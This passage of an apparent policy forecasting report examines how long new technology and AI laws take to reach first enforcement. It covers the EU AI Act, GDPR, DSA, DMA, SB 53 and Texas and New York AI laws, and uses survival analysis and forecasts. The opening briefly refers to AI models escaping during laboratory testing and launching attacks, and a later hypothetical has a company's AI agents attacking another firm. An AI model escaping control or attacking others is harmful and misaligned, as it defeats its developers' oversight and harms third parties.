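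On 4 December Bloomberg reported that formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic could open that month or in January. The Commission replied that it had only sent requests and was assessing the answers (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). Neither a request nor a formal investigation counts as first enforcement, so the time to first enforcement of the Act's rules on general-purpose models is a censored observation. The Commission had imposed no fine 16 months after the duties began and four months after it gained the power to do so.

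A case over the attacks would face an early dispute about whether the Act covers models that escape during testing. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised the question, and Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reported that lawyers disagreed. The Act exempts research, testing and development on a model before its release. But its article on systemic risk requires providers to assess risks to the Union that may come from a model's "development" as well as from its sale or use. The Commission could argue that OpenAI and Anthropic, which already sell advanced models in Europe, failed to assess a risk that arose in their own laboratories. The companies could answer that the exemption would mean little if the duty applied inside the laboratory. The Commission asked whether any European organisation had been hit because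 a risk confined to American companies might fall outside the systemic risk article.

Meanwhile, the Commission has used an older law against AI, opening a formal investigation of X under the Digital Services Act in January 2026 over sexualised images made with Grok (Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026)). California similarly sued OpenAI under its unfair competition law.

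### The code of practice

The AI Office has to judge compliance with duties that the Act states in general terms. To fill in the details, independent experts drafted the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety chapter applies only to the most capable models, and its signatories promise to write a safety framework, test for the same four risks that OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework covers, and report serious incidents.

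Soares (2026) reports in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed the code. Musk's company signed only the safety chapter. Meta did not sign, saying the code created legal uncertainty and went further than the Act.

Signing the code of practice is voluntary and gives companies less protection than they might expect. According to the omnibus, codes of practice have "limited legal effect" and do not create a presumption that a signatory complies with the law. Signing does give a company an accepted way to show compliance. The Commission has said it will focus on whether signatories follow the code, while companies that don't sign must explain how they meet each duty and can expect more questions. It also promised to treat signatories leniently for the first year if they were implementing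 the code in good faith, and the Act requires it to consider commitments made under a code when it sets a fine.

The code therefore binds companies less tightly than SB 53 binds large developers to their own frameworks. A signatory that misses a commitment has not automatically broken the Act, but it loses its easiest defence, and the Commission can judge it against a written standard it agreed to. Companies that did not sign are not judged against the code but still have the same duties under the Act, so Meta probably gained little by refusing to sign.

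The code is stricter about incidents than California's law. It asks signatories to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving a model within five days of learning about it, even if nobody was injured. Much still depends on companies being candid. In a November letter summarised by Uuk, a group of European nonprofits and researchers told EU leaders that the most demanding duties rely on what providers declare about themselves, and that the EU should build the capacity to check those declarations.

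### First fines under three older laws

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, has applied since 25 May 2018. Austria's regulator issued one of the first fines that September, €4,800 against a betting shop whose security camera filmed the pavement. The first large fine came on 21 January 2019, when the French regulator fined Google €50 million over how it obtained consent for personalised advertising. Activists had filed the complaints that led to this fine in the law's first days.

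Regulators took much longer to impose fines in the hundreds of millions of euros. Luxembourg's regulator fined Amazon €746 million in July 2021. Ireland's regulator fined WhatsApp €225 million that September and Meta €1.2 billion in May 2023, almost exactly five years after the GDPR took effect.

The Digital Services Act (DSA) governs how online platforms handle illegal content, advertising and risks to users. It began to apply to the largest platforms in late August 2023. The Commission opened its first formal proceedings that December, against X. In December 2025 it fined the company €120 million over its paid "verified" badges, its advertising records and researchers' access to data.

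The Digital Markets Act (DMA) restricts how the biggest technology companies, which it calls gatekeepers, may favour their own services. The first gatekeepers had to comply with its main duties from 7 March 2024. The Commission opened investigations into Apple, Google's parent company and Meta 18 days later. On 23 April 2025 it fined Apple €500 million and Meta €200 million.

| Law | Duties began | Months to first formal proceedings | Months to first fine | Months to first fine over €100 million |
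|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR | May 2018 | – | 4 or less | 38 |
| DSA, largest platforms | August 2023 | 4 | 27 | 27 |
| DMA, gatekeepers | March 2024 | Under 1 | 13 | 13 |
| AI Act, general-purpose models | August 2025 | None after 16 | None after 16 | None after 16 |

The GDPR's four months are weak evidence of how soon an AI developer will face enforcement. Dozens of national and regional regulators could act under that law, against every kind of business, so one of them was bound to find an easy case. Under the AI Act, only the Commission can fine model providers, and there are a few dozen of them. The DSA and the DMA are better comparisons because the Commission itself enforces them against a short list of large firms.

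The AI Act also differs from all three because its duties for models began a year before the power to fine, so it may be fairer to count from August 2026. If the Commission opened an AI Act case that December, it would have acted about as quickly as it did under the DSA, but more slowly than under the DMA.

### Why the larger fines took years

Under the GDPR, a company that operates across the EU deals mainly with the regulator in the country where it has its European headquarters. For Meta, Apple and later Google, that country was Ireland, so the Irish regulator became responsible for a large part of the industry. It had to send each draft decision to the other countries' regulators, which could object. Its inquiry into WhatsApp, which Meta owns, opened in December 2018 and took 33 months. The Irish regulator proposed a fine of between €30 million and €50 million, other regulators objected,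 and the European Data Protection Board, on which they all sit, made it reconsider the sum. The French regulator could act against Google in eight months only because Google's Irish office did not yet control the data processing in question.

The AI Act avoids this problem for models by giving the Commission sole power to enforce the rules on them. But the DSA also put the Commission in charge of the largest platforms, and its first fine still took 27 months. The companies' rights of defence account for some of that time. Before fining a company, the Commission must set out its preliminary findings, let the company see the evidence and consider its reply. X received preliminary findings seven months after its case opened, and the fine followed 17 months later. The AI Act also requires preliminary findings.

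Some cases end without a fine, so a table that counts only fines would miss them. In April 2024 the Commission opened DSA proceedings over TikTok Lite, an app that rewarded users for watching videos. TikTok promised to withdraw the rewards programme from the EU, and by August the Commission had made the promise binding and closed the case.

The AI Office is also short of staff. Soares reports that it had 145 employees in July 2026, of whom 34 worked on regulation and compliance and 38 on AI safety. That is roughly one compliance official for each provider that received the first requests. The Commission has asked for 38 more posts, subject to the 2027 budget. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a nonprofit that campaigned for early use of the powers, wanted the office to focus on the few companies with the most capable models. She expected the first three to six months to set the tone for years, and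 four months had passed by December.

The effect of American pressure is harder to measure. After the Commission announced an €890 million DMA fine on Google in 2026, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and threatened that it would pay "a very big price". The US government had already barred a former EU commissioner, Thierry Breton, from entering the country over his role in digital regulation. Trade talks may have delayed some decisions or reduced some fines, but the Commission does not publish its reasons for waiting. It fined Google despite American pressure, so such pressure probably affects the timing and size of penalties more than whether the Commission imposes them. OpenAI and Anthropic are both American, so any fine on them would become part of the same dispute.

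### Companies fight the decision, not the law

In the EU, a company can almost never bring a pre-enforcement challenge like xAI's in California. The EU's courts let private parties challenge legislation directly only if it concerns them individually, and a general regulation hardly ever does. Member states don't have to meet this condition, but they rarely sue over digital laws. Poland challenged part of the 2019 copyright directive on free speech grounds and lost in 2022.

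Companies instead wait for a decision addressed to them and ask the General Court, the EU's lower court, to annul it. They can argue in the same suit that the underlying rule is invalid. Amazon did so after the Commission designated it a very large platform under the DSA, claiming that the rule violated its fundamental rights, and lost in November 2025. ByteDance, TikTok's owner, lost its challenge to its DMA designation in July 2024, after failing to have the designation suspended while the case was pending. Meta and TikTok won in September 2025, when the court annulled the decisions setting their DSA supervision fees. But the court objected to how the Commission had set its calculation method, and it left the fees in place while the Commission corrected the mistake.

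The other route is through national courts. A judge who doubts what an EU law means, or whether it is valid, can ask the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court. In 2014, after questions from Irish and Austrian judges, the Court struck down the EU's 2006 directive on keeping telephone and internet records. The directive had by then been in force for eight years, so this route is unlikely to spare a developer the cost of complying.

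Questions that national courts refer to the Court of Justice can also change how a law works. In October 2019 Berlin's regulator fined the property company Deutsche Wohnen €14.5 million under the GDPR for keeping tenants' data too long, but a local court dismissed the case. The appeal court asked the Court of Justice for guidance. In December 2023 it held that regulators can fine a company without identifying a guilty employee, but only if the company acted intentionally or negligently. The ruling settled this basic point more than five years after the GDPR took effect, and the case went back to Berlin.

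Appeals have cut several other GDPR fines. A German court reduced one on the telecoms company 1&1 from €9.55 million to €900,000, and a Swedish court reduced one on Google from 75 million to 52 million kronor. France's highest administrative court upheld the €50 million Google fine in 2020. A Luxembourg tribunal upheld Amazon's fine in March 2025, almost four years after the decision, though that was only the first level of appeal. These are prominent cases, not a representative sample, and the overall success rate of appeals is hard to calculate because they go to separate national courts. Regulators sometimes reduce a proposed fine before any appeal. Britain's proposed fining British Airways £183 million in 2019 and fined it £20 million the next year.

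Appeals against fines on model providers will go straight to the EU courts. Under Article 101, the Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase a fine. A provider that appeals therefore takes a small risk of a larger fine, which its American counterparts do not face, and it may wait years to learn what the rule it broke requires.

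## What the record shows: waiting times, challenges and narrowing

The first fines under the EU's older digital laws took between 4 and 27 months, and first cases in the United States have taken from one month to almost seven years. With waits this varied, no single law is a good guide to the next. A forecaster can do better by pooling the laws, including those that have not yet led to a fine or case, and checking how much the result depends on which laws are chosen. Five more laws can be added to those already described.

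### Five more data points

Congress passed the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA) in 1998, in the same package as the Child Online Protection Act, which courts blocked for ten years. COPPA regulates the data websites collect rather than the content they publish. A site aimed at children under 13 needs a parent's consent before it gathers a child's personal details. The FTC gave COPPA's effective date as 21 April 2000.

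The first COPPA case came either 3 or about 12 months after the law took effect, depending on whether one counts the case against Toysmart.com, a toy retailer. The FTC's *Children's Privacy* dates that case to 21 July 2000. Around the law's first anniversary, the FTC announced settlements with three groups of website operators, who paid a total of $100,000. When the agency later fined Lisa Frank, a maker of girls' toys, $30,000, it called this the fourth action under the COPPA rule. That numbering leaves out Toysmart, perhaps because that case was mainly about the bankrupt company's plan to sell its customer list.

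The anti-circumvention rule, part of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of October 1998, bans the sale of tools for breaking digital locks on copyrighted works. In July 2001 federal agents arrested Dmitry Sklyarov, a Russian programmer whose employer, ElcomSoft, sold such a tool. The U.S. Department of Justice's *DoJ Press Release on Sklyarov Prosecution* (2001) called the complaint against him "one of the first prosecutions" under the law. Six weeks later the U.S. Department of Justice (2001) announced the first indictment under the statute. A jury acquitted ElcomSoft in December 2002.

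The first criminal case came after 33 months, but film studios had already sued the publisher of a hacker magazine in January 2000 over software that unlocked DVDs. Because a private suit counts as first enforcement, the wait was at most 15 months. The defendants in both cases raised free speech objections. A federal appeals court rejected the publisher's in November 2001. It accepted that computer code is speech but held that Congress could regulate what the code does. ElcomSoft's motion, which EFF's *Intellectual Property* lists for a hearing on 1 April 2002, also failed.

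FOSTA, a 2018 US law on online sex trafficking, is a well-documented example of a law that created a criminal offence prosecutors hardly used. The offence covers running a website with the intent to promote or facilitate prostitution, and aggravated cases carry up to 25 years in prison. *Sex Trafficking* (2021), a report by Congress's audit office, the GAO, found that the Justice Department brought at least 11 criminal cases from 2014 to 2020 against people who controlled platforms in the online sex market. Only one of them used FOSTA's new offence, and prosecutors brought it in June 2020, 26 months after the law was enacted on 11 April 2018. One person sued for damages under the same section, and a court dismissed that case in March 2021.

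Officials told GAO that FOSTA was still new and that other statutes had worked well. For example, federal agents had seized Backpage, the largest site in the market, five days before FOSTA became law. Plaintiffs challenged FOSTA on free speech grounds in June 2018. A federal appeals court upheld it in 2023, but only after reading "promote or facilitate" to mean something close to aiding and abetting.

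California's Consumer Privacy Act took effect on 1 January 2020, and the state could enforce it from 1 July that year, according to Haynes Boone's *California Attorney General Announces First Enforcement Action Under CCPA*. The first action came on 24 August 2022, against the cosmetics retailer Sephora, which agreed to pay $1.2 million over claims that it had sold customers' information without telling them, KPBS (2022) reported. The law then gave companies 30 days to fix violations, and the California Attorney General said that Sephora had not done so. Violations fixed in time did not lead to a case, so the 32 months between the law taking effect and the first action are weak evidence of how soon the state began applying pressure. Individuals can sue only over certain data breaches, under a separate part of the law.

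Texas's Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act took effect on 1 January 2026 (Norton Rose Fulbright, *The Texas Responsible AI Governance Act*, 2025), the same day as SB 53. Ferraro and Saber (2025), in *Texas Just Created A New Model for State AI Regulation*, point out that it bans only a few intentional harms but gives the state wider powers to investigate. Only the Attorney General can enforce it, and companies have 60 days to cure a violation. In his signing message, attached to the Texas Legislature's *H.B. No. 149* (2025), Governor Greg Abbott told state agencies to protect federal funding if Congress barred states from enforcing AI rules.

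Texas sued OpenAI on 23 October 2026 without using the state's new AI law. The two counts rest on the state's deceptive trade practices law and the SCOPE Act, a children's online safety law, according to Bot Mutiny's *Texas Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over ChatGPT* (2026). The AI law forbids systems that encourage self-harm, which Texas accuses ChatGPT of doing, but only if the developer intended that result. The older deceptive trade practices law has no such requirement. Smalley's *Texas sues OpenAI for deceiving consumers about safety* (2026) reports that Texas is also asking for up to $10,000 per violation and for a court-appointed expert to approve new models.

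### All the laws in one table

The table uses the strict definition of first enforcement. Where officials and private plaintiffs can sue over the same duty, the earlier case sets the date. A plus sign marks a censored observation, counted up to 5 December 2026. The Take It Down Act has two rows because its two parts have different effective dates and enforcers. The EU AI Act's row covers only its duties for general-purpose models.

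| Law | Effective date | First enforcement | Months | Main constitutional challenge | Later change in reach | Who can enforce |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer Fraud and Abuse Act | Oct 1984 | Feb 1985 | 4 | Vagueness; one verdict set aside, 2009 | Widened, then narrowed | Prosecutors; injured parties since 1994 |
| Anti-circumvention rule | Oct 1998 | Jan 2000 | 15 or less | Free speech; upheld 2001 | Slightly narrowed | Prosecutors, injured parties |
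| COPPA | Apr 2000 | Jul 2000 | 3 | None known | Widened | FTC, state attorneys general |
| Virginia spam law | Jul 2003 | Before Nov 2004 | Under 16 | Free speech; struck down 2008 | Ended | State prosecutors |
| CAN-SPAM Act | Jan 2004 | Mar 2004 | 2 | Vagueness; rejected 2007 | None | FTC, prosecutors, states, internet providers |
| Illinois biometric law | 2008 | 2015 | About 80 | Free speech; rejected 2021 | None | Injured people |
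| State revenge porn laws | From 2013 | Varies | – | Free speech; upheld by six high courts | Slightly narrowed in Vermont | State prosecutors |
| FOSTA | Apr 2018 | Jun 2020 | 26 | Free speech; upheld 2023 | Slightly narrowed | Prosecutors, injured people |
| GDPR | May 2018 | Sep 2018 | 4 or less | – | None | Dozens of regulators |
| California privacy law | Jan 2020 | Aug 2022 | 32 | None known | Widened | Attorney General; later also a privacy agency |
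| New York City hiring law | Jul 2023 | None | 41+ | None known | None | One city department |
| Digital Services Act, largest platforms | Aug 2023 | Dec 2025 | 27 | Fundamental rights; rejected 2025 | None | European Commission |
| Digital Markets Act | Mar 2024 | Apr 2025 | 13 | – | None | European Commission |
| Take It Down Act, crimes | May 2025 | Jun 2025 | 1 | None known | None | Federal prosecutors |
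| Take It Down Act, platforms | May 2026 | None | 6+ | None known | None | FTC |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Aug 2025 | None | 16+ | – | None | European Commission |
| SB 53 | Jan 2026 | None | 11+ | None known | None | Attorney General |
| Texas AI law | Jan 2026 | None | 11+ | None known | None | Attorney General |
| Communications Decency Act | Feb 1996 | Blocked | – | Free speech; struck down 1997 | Indecency rules ended | Federal prosecutors |
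| Child Online Protection Act | Nov 1998 | Blocked | – | Free speech; blocked for good 2007 | Ended | Federal prosecutors |
| California design code | Due Jul 2024 | Blocked | – | Free speech; blocked 2023 | Replaced by stricter rules | Attorney General |
| California AB 2839 | Sep 2024 | Blocked | – | Free speech; struck down 2025 | Ended | Candidates, election officials, recipients |
| Colorado AI Act | Due Jun 2026 | Replaced | – | Several grounds; no ruling | Central duty dropped | Attorney General |
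| California AB 2013 | Jan 2026 | No enforcement clause | – | Free speech; pending | None | Attorney General, through general law |
| Minnesota nudification ban | Aug 2026 | None known | – | Free speech; pending | None | Attorney General, among others |

### Half the laws wait more than a year

Sixteen rows can be used to estimate waiting times. In each, no court had blocked the law, it had been in force for at least six months, and the date of any first case is known to within a few months. The estimate leaves out Virginia's spam law and the state revenge porn laws because their first cases can't be dated that precisely, and Minnesota's ban because it had been in force for less than six months.

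Eleven of the sixteen laws have had a first case, after waits of 1, 2, 3, 4, 4, 13, 15, 26, 27, 32 and about 80 months. The median wait is 13 months, but this leaves out the five laws that nobody has used.

The Kaplan–Meier method, which medical researchers use when some patients are still alive at the end of a trial, brings those five back in. Each law counts for as long as anyone has observed it. At every month in which some law had its first case, the forecaster takes the number of laws that were still waiting at the start and works out what share of them got through that month unused. Multiplying these shares together gives the chance that a law is still unused at any given age:

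S(t) = (1 − d₁/n₁) × (1 − d₂/n₂) × …

Here n is the number of laws under observation that had no case before a given month, d is the number that had their first case in that month, and the product runs over every month up to t with a first case.

| Month | Laws still waiting | First cases | Share getting through | Estimated share still unused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 1 | 15/16 | 94% |
| 2 | 15 | 1 | 14/15 | 88% |
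| 3 | 14 | 1 | 13/14 | 81% |
| 4 | 13 | 2 | 11/13 | 69% |
| 13 | 8 | 1 | 7/8 | 60% |
| 15 | 7 | 1 | 6/7 | 52% |
| 26 | 5 | 1 | 4/5 | 41% |
| 27 | 4 | 1 | 3/4 | 31% |
| 32 | 3 | 1 | 2/3 | 21% |
| 80 | 1 | 1 | 0/1 | 0% |

Between months 4 and 13 the number of laws drops from 11 to 8 because the Take It Down Act's platform duties, SB 53 and the Texas AI law are all less than 13 months old and leave the count at their current age. No law had a first case in that period. The estimate first falls below one half at 26 months, twice the median for the eleven laws that have been used.

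That figure is imprecise. The estimated share stays at 52% from month 15 until month 26, so a small change in the data could move the median by 11 months. The usual formula for sampling error gives a range of 4 to 32 months for the median. The estimated share falls to zero at the end only because the oldest law left in the sample was eventually used.

The method assumes that the laws still waiting have the same prospects as older laws had at the same age. That may be too optimistic here, because all five are recent and four are mainly about AI. PYMNTS's *State AGs Expand AI Enforcement Using Traditional Consumer Protection Laws* (2026) describes state attorneys general using long-standing consumer protection, licensing, privacy and advertising laws against AI products. FOSTA's history suggests that when older statutes work well, a new one can go years before its first case and then have few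 more.

The estimate also leaves out laws that courts blocked or legislatures replaced before officials or plaintiffs could use them, which happened to five of the 20 American laws in the table. If a quarter of new laws end that way and 48% of the rest have a first case within two years, then only about 36% of all new laws have a first case in that time.

### One office or many

In eight of the sixteen rows, only one public office can bring a case: the New York City, SB 53, Texas AI and California privacy laws, the Take It Down Act's platform duties, and the three EU laws that the Commission enforces. In the other eight, many prosecutors, several regulators, private plaintiffs or some mixture of these can bring one.

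| | Many possible enforcers | One public office |
|---|---|---|
| Laws | 8 | 8 |
| First case within six months | 5 | 0 |
| Median wait, counting unused laws | 4 months | 32 months |

If the type of enforcer made no difference, a split as uneven as five against none would occur by chance about once in 40 tries. The evidence is weaker than that, because dividing sixteen laws in several ways will probably produce one division that looks striking. Two of the eight single-office laws, California's privacy law and the EU AI Act, also at first gave the office no power to impose penalties. If the Commission's formal proceedings counted as enforcement, two of the eight would have had a first case within six months.

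Still, the difference has a plausible explanation. When many parties can enforce a law, the first case comes from whoever is quickest, while a single office may be short of staff or have other priorities. Politics can matter too. Klibanoff (2026) noted in *Ken Paxton sues ChatGPT-maker OpenAI* that Texas's Attorney General was running for the Senate with financial help from Elon Musk, whose AI company competes with OpenAI, and that Texas had taken no action against Musk.

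Five of the single-office laws have been in force for at least a year, and none had its first case in that first year. Nobody would conclude that the chance for the next such law is zero. The rule of succession, which the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace devised in the eighteenth century, gives a more sensible figure. If something has happened s times in n trials, the estimated chance that it happens next time is

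(s + 1) / (n + 2).

Laplace began by treating every possible rate, from 0% to 100%, as equally likely, and then updated on the trials. This is the same as adding two imaginary cases, one in which the event happened and one in which it did not. With no first cases within a year in five trials, the estimate is (0 + 1) / (5 + 2), or 14%. The same method gives a 95% range from almost zero to 46%.

### How often challenges succeed

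Constitutional challenges to 14 of the 20 American laws have led to a ruling or are still pending. Courts struck down or permanently blocked four laws (20% of all the laws and 29% of those challenged). They also blocked the California design code until the legislature replaced it, so it is fair to count that as a fifth loss. Six laws survived, two cases are pending, and the challenge to Colorado's law ended without a ruling on the law itself.

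Splitting the laws by subject is more useful. Here, a law counts as regulating speech if violating it depends on what someone publishes, sends or must state.

| Laws with a decided challenge | Number | Lost | Rule of succession | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 11 | 5 | 46% | 21–72% |
| Regulate speech | 8 | 5 | 60% | 30–86% |
| Do not regulate speech | 3 | 0 | 20% | 1–60% |

The two ranges overlap a great deal, so the numbers alone do not prove that speech laws are weaker. The legal explanation is stronger support for that conclusion, because judges apply their strictest tests to rules about content. The three laws in the last row are the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the Illinois biometric law and the anti-circumvention rule. The anti-circumvention rule is a borderline case because the court accepted that software is speech. Moving it to the other group would make the figures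 5 losses out of 9 and none out of 2.

Outcomes differ more clearly by when the challenge was made. In five of the decided cases, the challengers sued before anyone had enforced the law, and they won all but the challenge to FOSTA. In the other six, a defendant or a trial judge raised the objection after enforcement had begun, and only Virginia's spam law was struck down. Plaintiffs probably choose the weakest laws to attack early, and a judge may find it easier to strike down a law in the abstract than to free a defendant who has done something harmful. *Moody v. NetChoice*, the 2024 decision that made it harder to challenge a law as a whole, may have reduced the advantage of suing early.

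Six state high courts have upheld revenge porn laws and none has struck one down. Based on that record, the rule gives a 12.5% chance that a seventh court would strike one down, with a range up to 41%. The true uncertainty is larger because the six rulings were not independent.

### Courts narrow laws and legislatures widen them

Narrowing can mean anything from a small exception to the end of a law. A simple scale separates the cases:

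- 0: the law covers the same people and conduct as on its effective date.
- 1: a court or official has excluded conduct at the edges.
- 2: a large category of conduct, or a central duty, has gone.
- 3: the law, or the part under challenge, no longer applies at all.

Ten of the 24 laws in the table score 1 or more.

| Law | Grade | Who narrowed it | Time from effective date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Communications Decency Act, indecency rules | 3 | Supreme Court | 16 months |
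| Child Online Protection Act | 3 | Trial judge | Before it took effect |
| California design code | 3 | Trial judge | Before it took effect |
| California AB 2839 | 3 | Trial judge | 11 months |
| Virginia spam law | 3 | State supreme court | 5 years |
| Computer Fraud and Abuse Act | 2 | Courts, then prosecutors | 25 years |
| Colorado AI Act | 2 | Legislature | Before it took effect |
| FOSTA | 1 | Federal appeals court | 5 years |
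| Anti-circumvention rule | 1 | Federal appeals court | 6 years |
| Vermont revenge porn law | 1 | State supreme court | 3 years |

Courts narrowed nine of the ten. Several of the lower grades came from rulings that upheld the law, as with FOSTA and Vermont's revenge porn law. Four of the six laws that survived a constitutional challenge became narrower through that ruling or another.

The anti-circumvention case is an example of a grade of 1. A maker of garage door openers sued a competitor for selling a universal remote that worked with its openers. In 2004 a federal appeals court held that the remote was legal because nobody was using it to infringe a copyright. The rule still covers DVD-copying software, but it no longer gives manufacturers an easy way to block compatible products, at least in courts that follow that decision.

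Prosecutors narrowed a law only once, when the Justice Department limited its own use of the hacking law in 2022. Legislatures narrowed laws mainly before they took effect, while companies were lobbying against them. Colorado did this, and so did New York with its frontier AI law, the RAISE Act, which isn't in the table because its duties have not begun.

Three laws in the table grew after they took effect. Congress repeatedly widened the hacking law, and some appeals courts read it broadly until the Supreme Court stopped them. In 2013 the FTC extended COPPA's rules to photographs, location data and other information. California voters widened the state's privacy law through a ballot measure, a change that Jenner & Block's *California Attorney General Sends Strong Message in Fining Sephora* dates to 2023. California's replacement for its design code was also stricter than the law that judges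 had blocked. Legislators, voters or a regulator made all of these changes except the broad readings of the hacking law.

The scale leaves out changes in penalties, so Illinois's biometric law scores 0 despite the 2024 cut in damages.

### How much the answer moves

Laws enter a sample like this because somebody wrote about them, usually after a prosecution, a large settlement or a constitutional fight. A law that nobody has used or challenged leaves little record. Texas has had its own biometric privacy law since 2009. It is much less well known than Illinois's, and only the Attorney General can enforce it. The state first sued under it in February 2022, about 13 years later, over Meta's facial recognition. That case ended in a $1.4 billion settlement, Smalley notes. The Texas AI law (Texas Legislature, *H.B. No. 149*) amends the same statute.

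Texas was also among the fastest to enforce a new law. Crowell & Moring's *Texas Targets Big Tech With Wave of Suits and Investigations* reports that the state sued TikTok under the SCOPE Act in October 2024, about a month after that law took effect. The same state office took 13 years to use another technology law. Adding or removing single laws like these changes the median wait.

| Change to the sample or the counting | Median wait |
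|---|---|
| Sixteen laws, as above | 26 months |
| Ignore the laws still waiting | 13 months |
| American laws only | 26 months |
| Leave out any one of the six laws with waits over 15 months | 15 months |
| Add the SCOPE Act | 15 months |
| Add the Texas biometric law | 26 months |
| Count the Commission's formal proceedings as enforcement | 15 months |
| Use later dates for COPPA, anti-circumvention and the Take It Down Act's crimes | 26 months |

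Counting the unused laws gives a median wait of 15 or 26 months in every version, because no first case in the sample falls between those two points. Including Virginia's spam law would also bring the median to 15 months. Adding the Texas biometric law doesn't change the median, but it raises the estimated share of laws still unused after seven years from zero to 14%. The median is therefore steadier than the estimated share of laws that go unused for many years, and that share is probably higher among obscure laws than famous ones.

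Wrong dates can distort the record as much as a poor choice of laws. In April 2026 PYMNTS's *Musk’s xAI Sues Colorado Over Landmark AI Regulation* (2026) reported that Colorado's AI Act had taken effect on 1 February, although the legislature had moved the date to 30 June. In July AI Law Tracker gave the act's start date as January 2027, which is the start date of its replacement. Someone who relied on the PYMNTS article would have recorded the act as in force and unused, when it never took effect.

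The estimates for court challenges depend even more on how the laws are counted. The table treats the state revenge porn laws as one entry. If the six that reached a high court were counted separately, the estimated chance that a challenged speech law loses would fall from 60% to 40%. If the sample instead included the Arkansas and Ohio laws on minors' social media accounts, which judges permanently blocked in 2025, the estimate would rise to 67%.

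These figures are also biased because a law that a court strikes down attracts far more attention than one that nobody challenges. Suppose legislatures had passed another 20 technology laws that drew no lawsuits, which is probably an underestimate. The share of laws that lost in court would then fall from 25% to 12.5%, but the 60% figure for challenged speech laws would stay the same. The 60% figure is therefore a safer starting point once a suit has been filed.

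## Forecasts for the laws on frontier AI

A historical rate can be tested when it is applied to a question with a deadline. "Will California's Attorney General ask a court for penalties under SB 53 by 31 December 2027?" will have an answer by that date, whereas "Will SB 53 be enforced?" could stay open indefinitely. The percentages below for future events are this report's own estimates. Each starts from the record of earlier laws and is adjusted up or down for stated reasons.

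### How well anyone predicts legal outcomes

In 2004 Theodore Ruger, Pauline Kim, Andrew Martin and Kevin Quinn published a test of their statistical model against 83 legal experts in predicting the US Supreme Court's decisions in its 2002 term. The model used six general facts about each case, such as which appeals court it came from and what kind of party had appealed. The experts predicted cases in their own fields and could consult anything they liked. The model got 75% of the outcomes right and the experts 59%, although the two were about equally accurate on the votes of individual justices.

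In 2017, Daniel Katz, Michael Bommarito and Josh Blackman built a more ambitious model that covered almost two centuries of Supreme Court decisions and used only information available before each one. It predicted 70.2% of the outcomes correctly, but over the past century it beat a simple baseline by only about 5%. Crowds did better in the same researchers' separate study of a prediction tournament with more than 7,000 participants, where the best way of combining the guesses predicted 80.8% of outcomes correctly.

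Language models can read a case's arguments in addition to its general features. In 2024 the Supreme Court lawyer Adam Unikowsky gave the briefs from 37 cases to Claude 3 Opus, which reached the same result as the Court in 27. But in a 2025 experiment, Eric Posner and Shivam Saran gave GPT-4o a simulated war crimes appeal that 31 federal judges had already decided in an earlier study. The model followed precedent regardless of how sympathetic the defendant seemed, while sympathy swayed the judges. Such a model might mispredict a case in which the defendant's AI agents had attacked another company, if sympathy influenced the judges.

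All of these tests were easier than forecasting SB 53. The researchers mostly studied one court choosing between two results in existing disputes. They did not have to predict whether an official would bring a case at all. The estimates here therefore stay fairly close to the historical rates and have wide ranges.

Anyone can score these forecasts later with the Brier score, which is the square of the gap between the forecast and the result, where the result is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A forecast of 25% scores about 0.06 if the event does not happen and about 0.56 if it does. A set of forecasts that averages more than 0.25 did worse than answering 50% every time would have.

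| Question | Historical rate | Estimate | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalties sought under SB 53 by the end of 2027 | 20–25% | 25% | 12–45% |
| The same by the end of 2028 | 70–73% | 45% | 25–70% |
| First case under New York's RAISE Act by the end of 2027 | 11–14% | 8% | 2–20% |
| The same by the end of 2028 | 20% | 25% | 10–45% |
| Court challenge to a state frontier law by the end of 2027 | 35% | 30% | 15–50% |
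| Commission fine on a model provider by the end of 2028 | 75% | 45% | 25–65% |
| SB 53 amended and widened by the end of 2027 | – | 45% | 25–65% |
| SB 53 amended and narrowed by the end of 2027 | – | 5% | 1–12% |
| Federal law overriding SB 53 by the end of 2027 | – | 5% | 2–15% |

### A first case under SB 53

An amended complaint against OpenAI that added a claim for SB 53 penalties, or a complaint filed together with a settlement, would settle this question. An employee's retaliation suit or an unfair competition claim based on an alleged violation of SB 53 would not.

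A law unused after 11 months has an estimated 20% chance of being used by month 24, based on the eight laws that only one public office can enforce, or 25% based on all sixteen laws in the waiting-time sample. By month 36, which for SB 53 is the end of 2028, the estimates rise to 73% and 70%, but at most three laws account for that increase.

Several facts make an early SB 53 case more likely. Attorney General Bonta already has a lawsuit to which he could add a claim, a watchdog has publicly described three possible violations, and the law gives companies no cure period. But he could instead use the unfair competition law, which offers an injunction and possibly more money, and SB 53's heavier duties apply to only a handful of companies. PYMNTS reported in July that other state attorneys general have also preferred older laws.

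These considerations roughly cancel out for 2027. For 2028, the estimate is well below the historical rate because officials who succeed with an old law have less reason to try a new one, as happened with FOSTA. On these figures, the first case is probably slightly more likely to come after 2028 than before it.

The estimate for 2027 depends most on what Bonta's lawyers find inside OpenAI. If internal documents showed that the company had assigned no risk tiers to its models, the estimate would rise to about half. A ruling that threw out the nuisance claim would also make the state more likely to rely on SB 53. A settlement covering all of California's claims against OpenAI would cut the estimate to perhaps 15%, since the first defendant would then have to be another company.

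### A first case under the RAISE Act

New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027, so its first year ends on the deadline. None of the five laws enforced by a single office led to a case in its first year, which suggests a 14% chance of one under New York's law. If SB 53 and the Texas AI law also go through 2026 without a case, the record becomes none in seven and the estimate falls to 11%. The forecast is slightly lower still because the state has to set up its new frontier AI office, and a violation has to happen and be discovered before anyone can sue.

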